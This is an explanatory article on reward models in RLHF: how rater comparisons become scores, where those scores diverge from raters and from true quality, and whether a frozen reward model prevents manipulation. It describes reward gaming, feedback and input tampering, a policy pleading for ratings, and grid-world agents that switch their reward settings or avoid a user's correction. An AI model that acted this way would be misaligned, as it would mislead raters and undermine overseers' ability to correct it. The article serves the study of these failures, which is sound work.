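# Reward models in RLHF as predicted human approval

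## Reward models, live raters and tampering

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Training produces far more answers than people can judge, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments and use its scores to train the language model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a key component in the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

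Training with a reward model resembles an older proposal from AI safety research, which holds that a machine that follows a prediction of human approval has nothing to gain by flattering, deceiving or pressuring the human. Reward models are the closest thing to this proposal in wide use, so experience with them is evidence about whether it works.

### From one rated answer to a training loop

Suppose someone asks a language model whether 2100 will be a leap year. The right answer is no: a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it, and 400 does not divide 2100. A wrong but plausible answer is a confident yes, with a friendly explanation that 2100 divides evenly by four. A rater, meaning a person whom the developer pays or asks to judge answers for training, reads both and picks one. That judgment is rater approval. A careful rater looks up the rule and picks the first answer. A rater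 with forty more pairs to finish before lunch may well pick the second. (Raters are not the same people as users, who talk to the finished model and may leave a thumbs-up or a complaint.)

A reward model takes the question and one answer and outputs a single number. Its developers have trained it on past ratings until it tends to give higher numbers to the answers raters preferred, so the number is a prediction of approval. Nobody checks the answer against the calendar rule at this stage. If past raters tended to choose confident, friendly explanations over terse corrections, the wrong answer about 2100 can easily get the higher score.

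Developers accept the substitution because live rating would take too much of people's time. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error and needs a great many trials. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that an algorithm can take weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game, which makes feedback on every interaction impractical. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training recipe became the standard one, used 31,000 prompts. At one minute per answer and one answer per prompt, a single pass would take one rater about 517 hours, or about thirteen working weeks, and training would have to pause for each batch of ratings.

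RLHF has three steps. First, the developer samples answers from the language model and collects human judgments of them, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Second, the developer fits the reward model to these comparisons; InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy because it can be treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In the standard setup, each trial consists of one prompt, one answer and one score, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. In practice, Casper and colleagues note, developers repeat the steps or run them at the same time, so they can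 add new human judgments after the policy has changed.

The last step has a compact mathematical statement. The training algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from π, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the language model as it stood before this step. The first term is average predicted approval. The second is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages over the answers that the policy now gives. The result is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the price of movement.

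To see what β does, suppose the leap-year question has only the two answers above, each equally likely at the start, and the reward model scores the wrong one a point higher. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the two to add up to one. With β at 1, the wrong answer's share rises from 50 to 73 per cent. With β at 0.1, it passes 99.99 per cent. The penalty therefore limits how far any score can move the policy, whether or not the score is right. Lambert explains that developers want this limit because the starting model already has many abilities worth keeping, and because pushing hard for a high reward-model score leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers, or raters' opinion of them, falls.

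Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-n, they draw n answers to the same prompt and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. At n = 16, a live rater would have to read sixteen answers for each one delivered, which hardly anyone would pay for. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, even if it is worthless. If one answer in ten has a worthless feature, and the reward model scores answers with that feature above all others, best-of-16 delivers the feature whenever at least one of the sixteen answers has it. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent.

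RLHF is now one of several training stages. When a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and code, developers base the reward on that check. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then a round that combined such problems with reward models for general preferences. Developers still need reward models for the questions that no program can mark, which are also the ones where a rater's mistake is hardest to catch.

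### A prediction in place of a person

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later led the work that popularised RLHF, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. Whereas a goal-directed chess program plays to win, an approval-directed one plays the moves its overseer would think good, and will lose some games as a result.

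Christiano thought the trade-off was worthwhile, partly because errors in an approval-directed system should do less damage. An apathetic overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a careless assistant, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal may work against its owner and hide the fact. The proposal should also discourage manipulation. An agent that maximises the praise it will receive would favour a plan to talk the overseer into a foolish scheme and then be praised for it. An approval-directed agent would rate the same plan by what the overseer would say about it before being persuaded, and most people would object.

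In one version of Christiano's proposal, the overseer rates some actions, and the system learns to predict how the overseer would rate other actions and acts on those predictions. A reward model works in nearly the same way. Best-of-n is the closest match, since it generates several options and takes the one with the highest predicted approval. An important difference is that Christiano's agent estimates a judgment reached after long consideration, perhaps several hours, while a reward model predicts the judgment of someone who spent a few minutes on the answer.

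Leike and colleagues' 2018 research programme relies on a similar separation. A reward model learns from a person's feedback what to achieve, and an agent learns from the reward model how to achieve it. They add that an agent has no incentive to change its reward model if it plans by scoring future outcomes with the current one. This argument depends on conditions that an ordinary RLHF run may not meet.

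Separating the reward model from live raters also raises a rival worry, that a policy trained on predicted approval will follow the prediction's mistakes. If the reward model is fitted to the judgments of hurried raters, a user who asks about 2100 gets the answer a hurried rater would have approved, however well-intentioned the design. Leike and colleagues describe the question of whether developers can stop agents from exploiting errors in the reward model as possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

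They suggest exploring several remedies, including continuing to collect feedback while the agent trains, so that people can spot a loophole and correct it. But this weakens the protection that made the prediction attractive. If no rater sees a policy's answers, the policy cannot influence raters, but nobody corrects the reward model it is trained on. Once raters judge its answers again, the reward model can improve, but the answers can also influence the raters.

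### Tampering and gaming

The argument about predicted approval depends on distinguishing several things that people call "manipulation" or "reward hacking". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its reward. For example, a pupil tampers by breaking into the school's computer and changing the grade on an essay. The essay is no better, and the marking was fine until the pupil interfered with it.

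Feedback tampering influences the reward through the people or data that shape it. For example, if a restaurant guide learns its scores from diners' comment cards, a restaurant could tamper with the feedback by handing out free desserts just before the cards go round. Everitt and colleagues mention a possible large-scale case, in which some researchers suspect that social media algorithms alter users' emotional state to produce more "likes". If this is true, and the intended task is to show people useful content, they would count it as tampering by systems already in use.

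In input tampering, the reward process is unchanged but receives false information about the situation. The paper's example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. Casper and colleagues report a similar case with human raters, who judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images while it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the raters could not tell this from grasping. An ordinary chat answer offers fewer opportunities for this, since the reward model receives the whole question and answer, than an hour of work on a computer after which the rater sees only the language model's report.

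Gaming a reward doesn't require interfering with how it is produced. A pupil who pads an essay because the examiner gives marks for length is exploiting a poor marking scheme, but hasn't changed the scheme or the examiner. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering for this reason, although they don't keep the two fully separate. Later in the same paper they call input tampering a type of gaming, in which a doctored input leads the reward function to give the wrong reward. The distinction still matters in practice because the remedies differ. Leike and colleagues observe that a more accurate reward model would in principle fix gaming, while preventing tampering may require protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback.

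What counts as inappropriate depends on the designer's assumptions. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent is supposed to gather diamonds, but the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the square representing the user corrects the reward function, and two other squares let the agent switch the reward settings for rocks and diamonds itself. The agent that collects the most reward switches both settings to positive and gathers both. Walking around the user, so that the correction never happens, also counts as tampering because it too violates the designer's assumptions.

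Flattery is hard to classify in this scheme because it can be either gaming or feedback tampering, and the two look the same in a single rating. If a rater has always had a weakness for confident prose and an answer happens to be confident, the answer has exploited an existing flaw, which is gaming. But weeks of pleasant, assured answers may also make the rater more trusting, so that they approve things they would once have checked. The rater has then changed, and if the new ratings train the next reward model, this is feedback tampering.

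### Three quantities and three ways to fail

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people, distinguishes three rewards. The first is true quality, such as whether a program works or whether it is true that 2100 is a leap year. Establishing this usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The second is rater approval, which comes from individuals in a hurry, who overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The third is predicted approval, an automatic substitute for the rater's judgment that the policy is trained on directly. Because it is derived from rater approval, it inherits the raters' weaknesses and may add errors of its own.

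Write P for predicted approval, A for rater approval and Q for true quality, all on one scale. Write A₀ for what the rater would have said without any improper influence. Then

P − Q = (P − A) + (A − A₀) + (A₀ − Q)

which is only bookkeeping, since the middle terms cancel, but it separates the three ways in which a high score can attach to a bad answer. Give the wrong answer about 2100 a true quality of 0. A hurried rater would give it 0.5. After a month of agreeable answers the same rater gives it 0.7, and the reward model outputs 0.8. The gap of 0.8 then consists of 0.1 from a prediction that is wrong about the rater, 0.2 from influence on the rater, and 0.5 from a rater who was wrong about the answer to begin with.

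The error in the prediction, P − A, is rater-model divergence. It tends to grow during training because optimisation moves the policy away from the answers that raters saw, and Leike and colleagues note that learned models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on. This error is the easiest to find, because the developer can show the new answers to raters and compare their ratings with the model's predictions. Wen and colleagues consider it the less harmful kind, since a person who sees a plainly bad answer can reject it.

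Fresh ratings don't help when the rater is wrong about the answer, because the reward model agrees with the rater and both are mistaken. Casper and colleagues class this kind of failure as fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF can fully remove it. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked machine-written summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. To measure this kind of failure, experimenters need questions whose answers they already know.

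Influence on the rater is even harder to measure. A perfect reward model would reproduce the influenced judgment, so comparing the model with the rater would not reveal the influence. A test with known answers can show that the rater makes mistakes, but not why. Measuring the influence requires comparing the rater's judgments with those the same rater made before being influenced, or with those of similar people who never were. The influence cannot grow during one pass of optimisation against a fixed reward model, because no rater reads the answers. It can grow once developers collect a second round of ratings or begin to train on what users say.

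## How ratings become a reward model, and where the two disagree

### From choices to scores

A rater who compares two answers tells the developer only which one they picked. Training needs a number for each answer on its own. Developers usually get from choices to numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

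P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by 1 and 95 per cent if A leads by 3. The lead is also the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, comparisons can therefore reveal only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 2.3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set a zero point by shifting the scores so that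 the answers their raters had written averaged zero.

The developer fits the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This means minimising a loss, which for one comparison is −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ). The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores much lower.

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 75 of them pick A. Writing d for the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

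L(d) = −0.75 ln σ(d) − 0.25 ln σ(−d)

A gap of 0, which predicts an even split, gives a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 gives a higher loss, 0.80, because it predicts that only 5 raters in 100 will pick B, when 25 did. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the predicted share equals the actual share. This means σ(d) = 0.75, so d = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If only 60 of the 100 raters had picked A, the best gap would be ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

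The 0.41 gap measures only how lopsided the vote was, not how much better A is. It would be the same whether the other 40 raters found A slightly stiff or thought it would get somebody hurt.

Raters never see most of the answers that a reward model scores, so a developer can't fit each score separately. Instead, the developer takes a language model already trained on a large amount of text and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The new layer's input is a list of features that represents the question and answer (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B). If the features stayed fixed, the score would be a weighted sum of them, and fitting it would be an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two answers a rater compared. In practice, training also adjusts the rest of the network, which changes the features. A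 new answer gets a high score if its features resemble those of answers that raters chose, whatever the raters' reasons were.

Ouyang and colleagues saved rating time by asking raters to rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as independent, this repetition made the reward model overfit within a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single step prevented the overfitting.

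### Whose approval the score predicts

The raters for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters often had to guess what someone else had wanted. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to broader human values.

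Helpfulness and harmlessness could conflict when a request was potentially harmful. The researchers asked raters to prioritize helpfulness when labeling the training data. For the final evaluation, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. The same contractor could therefore approve an answer during training and reject it during evaluation, and the reward model learned from the training labels.

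The ratings also cover only some kinds of answer. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved answers from earlier models trained to imitate human-written examples, and some involved answers from models trained with reinforcement learning.

A reward model predicts only how often the contractors who rated its training data, given the instructions and time they had, would pick one answer over another when both resemble an earlier policy's outputs.

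### How accurate the prediction is

InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of raters in its training data 72.4 per cent of the time. To test it on new raters, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only to 69.6 per cent. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so this is weak evidence about how well the model would predict anyone else's choices.

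InstructGPT's reward model predicted raters' choices 72 per cent of the time. Guessing would get 50 per cent, and the raters agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time. (A separate group who had contributed no training data agreed 77.3 per cent of the time.) The best possible accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread. If every pair of answers divided the raters in the same proportion, the 72.6 per cent agreement would mean that about 84 per cent of them preferred the same answer in each pair, and a predictor that always chose the majority's answer would be right that often. If the raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same predictor would be right only 72.6 per cent of the time. The reward model's accuracy was therefore somewhere between almost the best possible and about 11 points below it.

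Agreement between raters probably varies with the difficulty of the comparison. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of machine-written summaries, reports that researchers agreed with each other on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest. They agreed on about 95 per cent of the comparisons they had discussed.

Most tests of newer reward models instead measure whether the model scores good answers above bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, which guessing would achieve 25 per cent of the time. The best of more than 100 models, the openly available Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 98.4 per cent at telling relevant answers from ones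 that missed the point, but 77.6 per cent in mathematics and 66.3 per cent on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

RewardBench 2 compares predicted approval with an answer key meant to reflect true quality, which programs, language models and people helped to check. A reward model that faithfully predicted hurried raters would lose points wherever those raters were wrong. A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the strongest reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. RewardBench 2 is harder, with scores about 20 points lower on average, and Malik and colleagues report that its scores track best-of-n results well.

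Reward models do less well when compared with people's own judgments. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used rankings from a website where over 12,000 people had made about 1.8 million pairwise comparisons of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Ten leading reward models scored more than 7,000 of the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Their average rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.29, which means that a model and the public put roughly 65 per cent of pairs in the same order. The models' correlation with one another was 0.55, or about 78 per cent of pairs.

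Some of this gap arises because the website's visitors saw pictures, chose for themselves, and were not the raters whose judgments had trained the models. Still, the visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. The models also differed from one another. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

### When raters disagree with one another

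The worked example above kept all 100 votes, but many developers don't. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is standard to collect several ratings of each pair and train only on the majority's choice, which gives a 60–40 split the same label as a unanimous vote.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets. Raters disagreed on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and on 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. These figures leave out pairs on which every rater had little or no preference. HelpSteer2's original release had dropped the pairs with the most disagreement, so anyone who trained on it would have seen more agreement among raters than there actually was.

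The researchers read samples of these disagreements and put most of them down to taste or vague questions. Differing preferences about answer length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors in an answer played a part in 14 and 24 per cent. The tasks differed from those in the summarisation study, which may explain why discussion removed nearly all disagreement there. Two people discussing a summary can go back to the original text, but no text can settle whether a poem about refried beans should be funnier.

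Training a reward model on individual votes instead of majority labels does little to help it distinguish pairs that divide raters from pairs on which they agree. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average 79 per cent chance of being picked. Training on individual votes lowered this to 67 per cent, but with either kind of training, the model was about as decisive on pairs that divided the raters. Even when the gap between two answers' rewards fits the raters' split perfectly, the policy can exaggerate that split. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 turns a 60–40 split among raters into a 98–2 split in what the policy writes.

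In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns from people who want different things. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its customers, mostly students from well-off families, whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

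Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 point from each of the 80 per cent who are well off, because it annoys them, and gives 10 points to each of the 20 per cent who are not. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention it. But four raters in five prefer the answer without it, so a Bradley-Terry model scores that answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

When there are more than two possible answers, a reward model can score one highest even though most raters prefer another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting orders answers by their average share of wins against all the others. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent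 of comparisons against each of the others, so it averages 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so it averages 70 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B above A, the first choice of 60 per cent of raters. Without C, A would have scored highest. A score can thus depend on which other answers the developer collected, including bad ones that nobody would deliver.

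A Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the 60 per cent who favour A falsely ranked B last, A would come first. Raters can therefore steer the system by misreporting their preferences, whereas the usual worry about predicted approval is that the system will influence the raters.

More comparisons would not solve the Pell Grant problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. A developer could ask raters to put a number on how strongly they feel, and scores fitted to those numbers would recover the average if the numbers were accurate. But this would give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

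### Length, confidence and other surface cues

A reward model can also be wrong about preferences that raters share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers that a language model had rewritten to differ mainly in one feature, such as jargon, vagueness, length or the use of lists. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the reward models' scores. The two conflicted in 39.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models did worse than chance. As a feature became stronger, the models were more likely to score the answer higher (a correlation of +0.36), while people were less likely to choose it (−0.12).

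These pairs isolate disagreement between raters and models well, because people judged exactly the same text as the models. But the pairs were designed to expose weaknesses, so 39.4 per cent is not the error rate on ordinary answers.

The training data suggest how such a conflict can arise. Among 2,500 comparisons from the collection used to train the four reward models, raters picked the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one of the two had any, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.18 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The raters may have liked those answers for other reasons, such as accuracy, since people who know a subject tend to use its vocabulary. If the reward model gives the jargon itself a higher score, that small bonus decides every comparison in which the answers are otherwise equal, so the model always applies a preference that raters showed only slightly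 more than half the time. Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse reduced the rate of conflict, but only to 32.5 per cent.

The best-known cue of this kind is length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collected correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, both about 180 words long, and had a language model lengthen the correct ones to about 480 words. The long versions were still correct, so a reward model should prefer them to the incorrect solutions as often as it prefers the short correct ones. An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but often favoured the correct one once it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, had the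 opposite fault and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one.

Expressions of doubt had a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the five reward models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6 per cent on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to give the one without the hedge a higher score. Training an assistant on such scores would reward it for sounding sure, whether or not it was right.

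These experiments compare scores with correct answers, not with raters' choices, so they can't show whether the fault began with the reward model or with raters who like confident answers. The penalty on long answers is easier to explain, since it appeared in models whose developers had tried to correct a preference for long answers.

Some of these errors can be reduced with little loss of accuracy. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal features that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it before computing the score. They did the same for length and for the order in which options appear. All three corrections reduced the bias in at least some of the models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent at worst. The method did not work for the preference for answers that agree with the user, because removing it also removed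 the models' ability to detect when the user was right. They also found a bias towards or against the writing style of particular language models, which accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in the ranking of scores on average and 4 to 16 per cent in the worst cases.

### Values that no rater supplied

A reward model begins as a language model that has already learned patterns from text before it is trained on ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this earlier learning survives. They began with two reward models that one developer had trained on the same ratings, one built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based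 model favored variants of "Freedom".

To see whether this pattern was general, they scored words from a psychologists' list that separates "agency" (success, ability, freedom) from "communion" (love, family, friendship). They tested ten leading reward models on 27 positive versions of the question, such as the one about the greatest thing ever, and 27 negative ones, such as "the worst thing ever". On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On the negative versions, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. The original language models, before any training on human preferences, showed the same contrast in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

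The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same ratings and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models shrank early on, but it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never disappeared. Because the ratings were the same, the raters can't have caused the remaining difference.

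In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap shrank as the datasets grew, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Where there are too few ratings to settle a question, the reward model's scores reflect what the language model already contained. More data may not always close the gap. After 100,000 comparisons, models based on Qwen, a Chinese family, still differed from both of the others. Another team's models, trained with a method designed to preserve more of the original network, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000.

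One-word answers to a grand question are far from ordinary chatbot use, and the researchers' own reward models were small. But the contrast also appears in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and early tests with longer answers gave similar results. Reward models also seem to inherit traits unrelated to values from the language models they are built on. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are common in English, sometimes even when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Raters probably did not judge answers that way, but language models are first trained to predict likely words.

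### Why a good average can hide large errors

Suppose one test comparison in 500 includes an answer with an invented legal citation, and the reward model always scores that answer higher. If it makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 99.8 per cent. The training loss is also an average, so correcting the error would barely lower it, and training may not correct it. Accuracy also measures only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A bad answer that wins by 0.1 therefore lowers accuracy as much as one that wins by 10, although a policy trained to get high scores is far more likely to learn to produce the second.

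Siththaranjan and colleagues measured a case of this using ratings that Anthropic had published. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third model on both halves, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Training data | Accuracy on helpfulness | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scored higher |
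|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The combined model is only a few points less accurate than the specialist on helpfulness, but it scores the harmful answer above the safe one on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Its training data did not include which instructions each rater had followed, so it blended two standards that conflict sharply on jailbreak prompts but rarely in ordinary conversation. When the researchers had a model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer and used the low end, the harmful answer scored higher on 13.4 per cent of the jailbreak prompts, and helpfulness accuracy was 66.2 per cent.

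Reward models may generally be least reliable on bad answers. When Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with the website's, they found a correlation of 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Most of the models ranked "The Holocaust", which people had ranked last, substantially higher. The model that ranked "Sports bra" first was 17th on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time.

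An ordinary test set may contain few of the answers that matter most, the ones that exploit the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examined such answers from policies that had learned to produce them, using four language models and 15 datasets. In the internal features of a reward model built for the purpose, these answers were consistently far from what the starting model tended to write, so raters who judge only the starting model's answers would hardly ever see one.

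## What a frozen reward model does and does not protect

Even an inaccurate reward model might keep a policy from manipulating people. Developers usually freeze the reward model while the policy trains, meaning they stop updating its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every score then comes from a fixed calculation on a question and an answer. No person reads the answer before it is scored, so the policy cannot get a higher score by changing somebody's mind.

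### The causal argument

A causal influence diagram makes this argument precise. Its points include an agent's decisions and rewards, and its arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. This requires a chain of arrows from the decision, through the event, to the reward. Without such a chain, the agent cannot have the goal, however capable it is, but a chain doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

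With a frozen reward model, two chains meet at the score:

ratings → reward model → score

question → answer → score

The raters finished their work before the policy wrote anything, so its answers cannot change their ratings. Suppose the policy generates an answer that incorrectly states that 2100 will be a leap year and pleads for a high rating because its job depends on it. A live rater might feel sorry for the policy and give the answer a high rating. With a frozen reward model, the plea will raise the score only if the model's fixed calculation happens to give higher scores to text that contains pleas.

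A policy trained against a frozen reward model may well learn to plead. If past raters gave in to pleas, the reward model has learned to score them highly, and training will make them more common. Freezing the reward model removes the reward for changing a person, but the policy is still rewarded for writing the kind of text that swayed past raters, and users will later read that text.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) compares reward modelling with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent is rewarded according to the user's real preferences but has to infer them. In reward modelling, the user's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback data. Freezing the model therefore also preserves the effects of any influence on the raters before or during data collection.

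### Planning with the current reward function

Leike and colleagues argued that an agent has no incentive to change its reward model if it scores future outcomes with the current one. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation, and worked out when the argument holds. Write S_t for the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t for the settings of the reward function at that time. At time k, the two kinds of agent maximise different sums over future times t:

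standard agent: Σ R(S_t ; Θ_t)

current-reward-function agent: Σ R(S_t ; Θ_k)

If a plan would change the settings so that everything earns a high reward, the standard agent counts the extra reward as a gain. The other agent evaluates the plan with the current settings, so it finds no gain.

Their grid world of rocks and diamonds shows that this is only part of the answer. The agent can let the user correct its faulty reward function or switch the settings itself, and its best plan depends on how it evaluates its options:

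| Agent | How it evaluates a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | With the settings that will apply at each moment | Switches both settings to positive, gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, anticipating changes | With today's settings, knowing that later settings will guide its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, gathers rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | With today's settings, as if they would guide all its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, gathers diamonds |
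| Direct learning | By its best estimate of what the user intends | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | With the settings that would have resulted if a fixed, harmless policy had acted | Predicts the user's correction, gathers diamonds |

The agent that anticipates changes can foresee that, once corrected, it will clear rocks to make room for diamonds. That would be a loss under its current reward function, so it avoids the user. Scoring plans with the current reward function removes the incentive to inflate the reward, but it can create an incentive to prevent a correction. The agent that ignores changes has neither incentive, so it passes the user on its way and the correction takes effect.

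These results depend on several assumptions. Both current-reward-function agents need a private reward function, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect it, an agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the reward settings. For the agent that anticipates changes, Everitt and colleagues add that the settings must carry no useful information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might tamper with them to learn from the user's reaction.

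The last two agents in the table use uninfluenceable learning. An agent of this kind cannot change, on average, what it will conclude about the right reward, so its only incentive is to learn more. This is usually good, although the agent might learn more by interrogating the user forcefully. Direct learning requires the designer to specify how a user's corrections relate to the user's intentions. The agent cannot learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intended reward, and if the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. A counterfactual agent instead predicts what the user would have done had the harmless policy acted. It can learn to predict this from experience, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Both methods can take a lot of computation.

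### How close an RLHF run comes

A policy trained against a frozen reward model is most like the agent that ignores changes. The objective includes only the current reward model, and in the standard setup each trial ends once the reward model scores the answer. If the developer plans to replace the reward model next month, this month's training does not reward the policy for preventing or causing the replacement.

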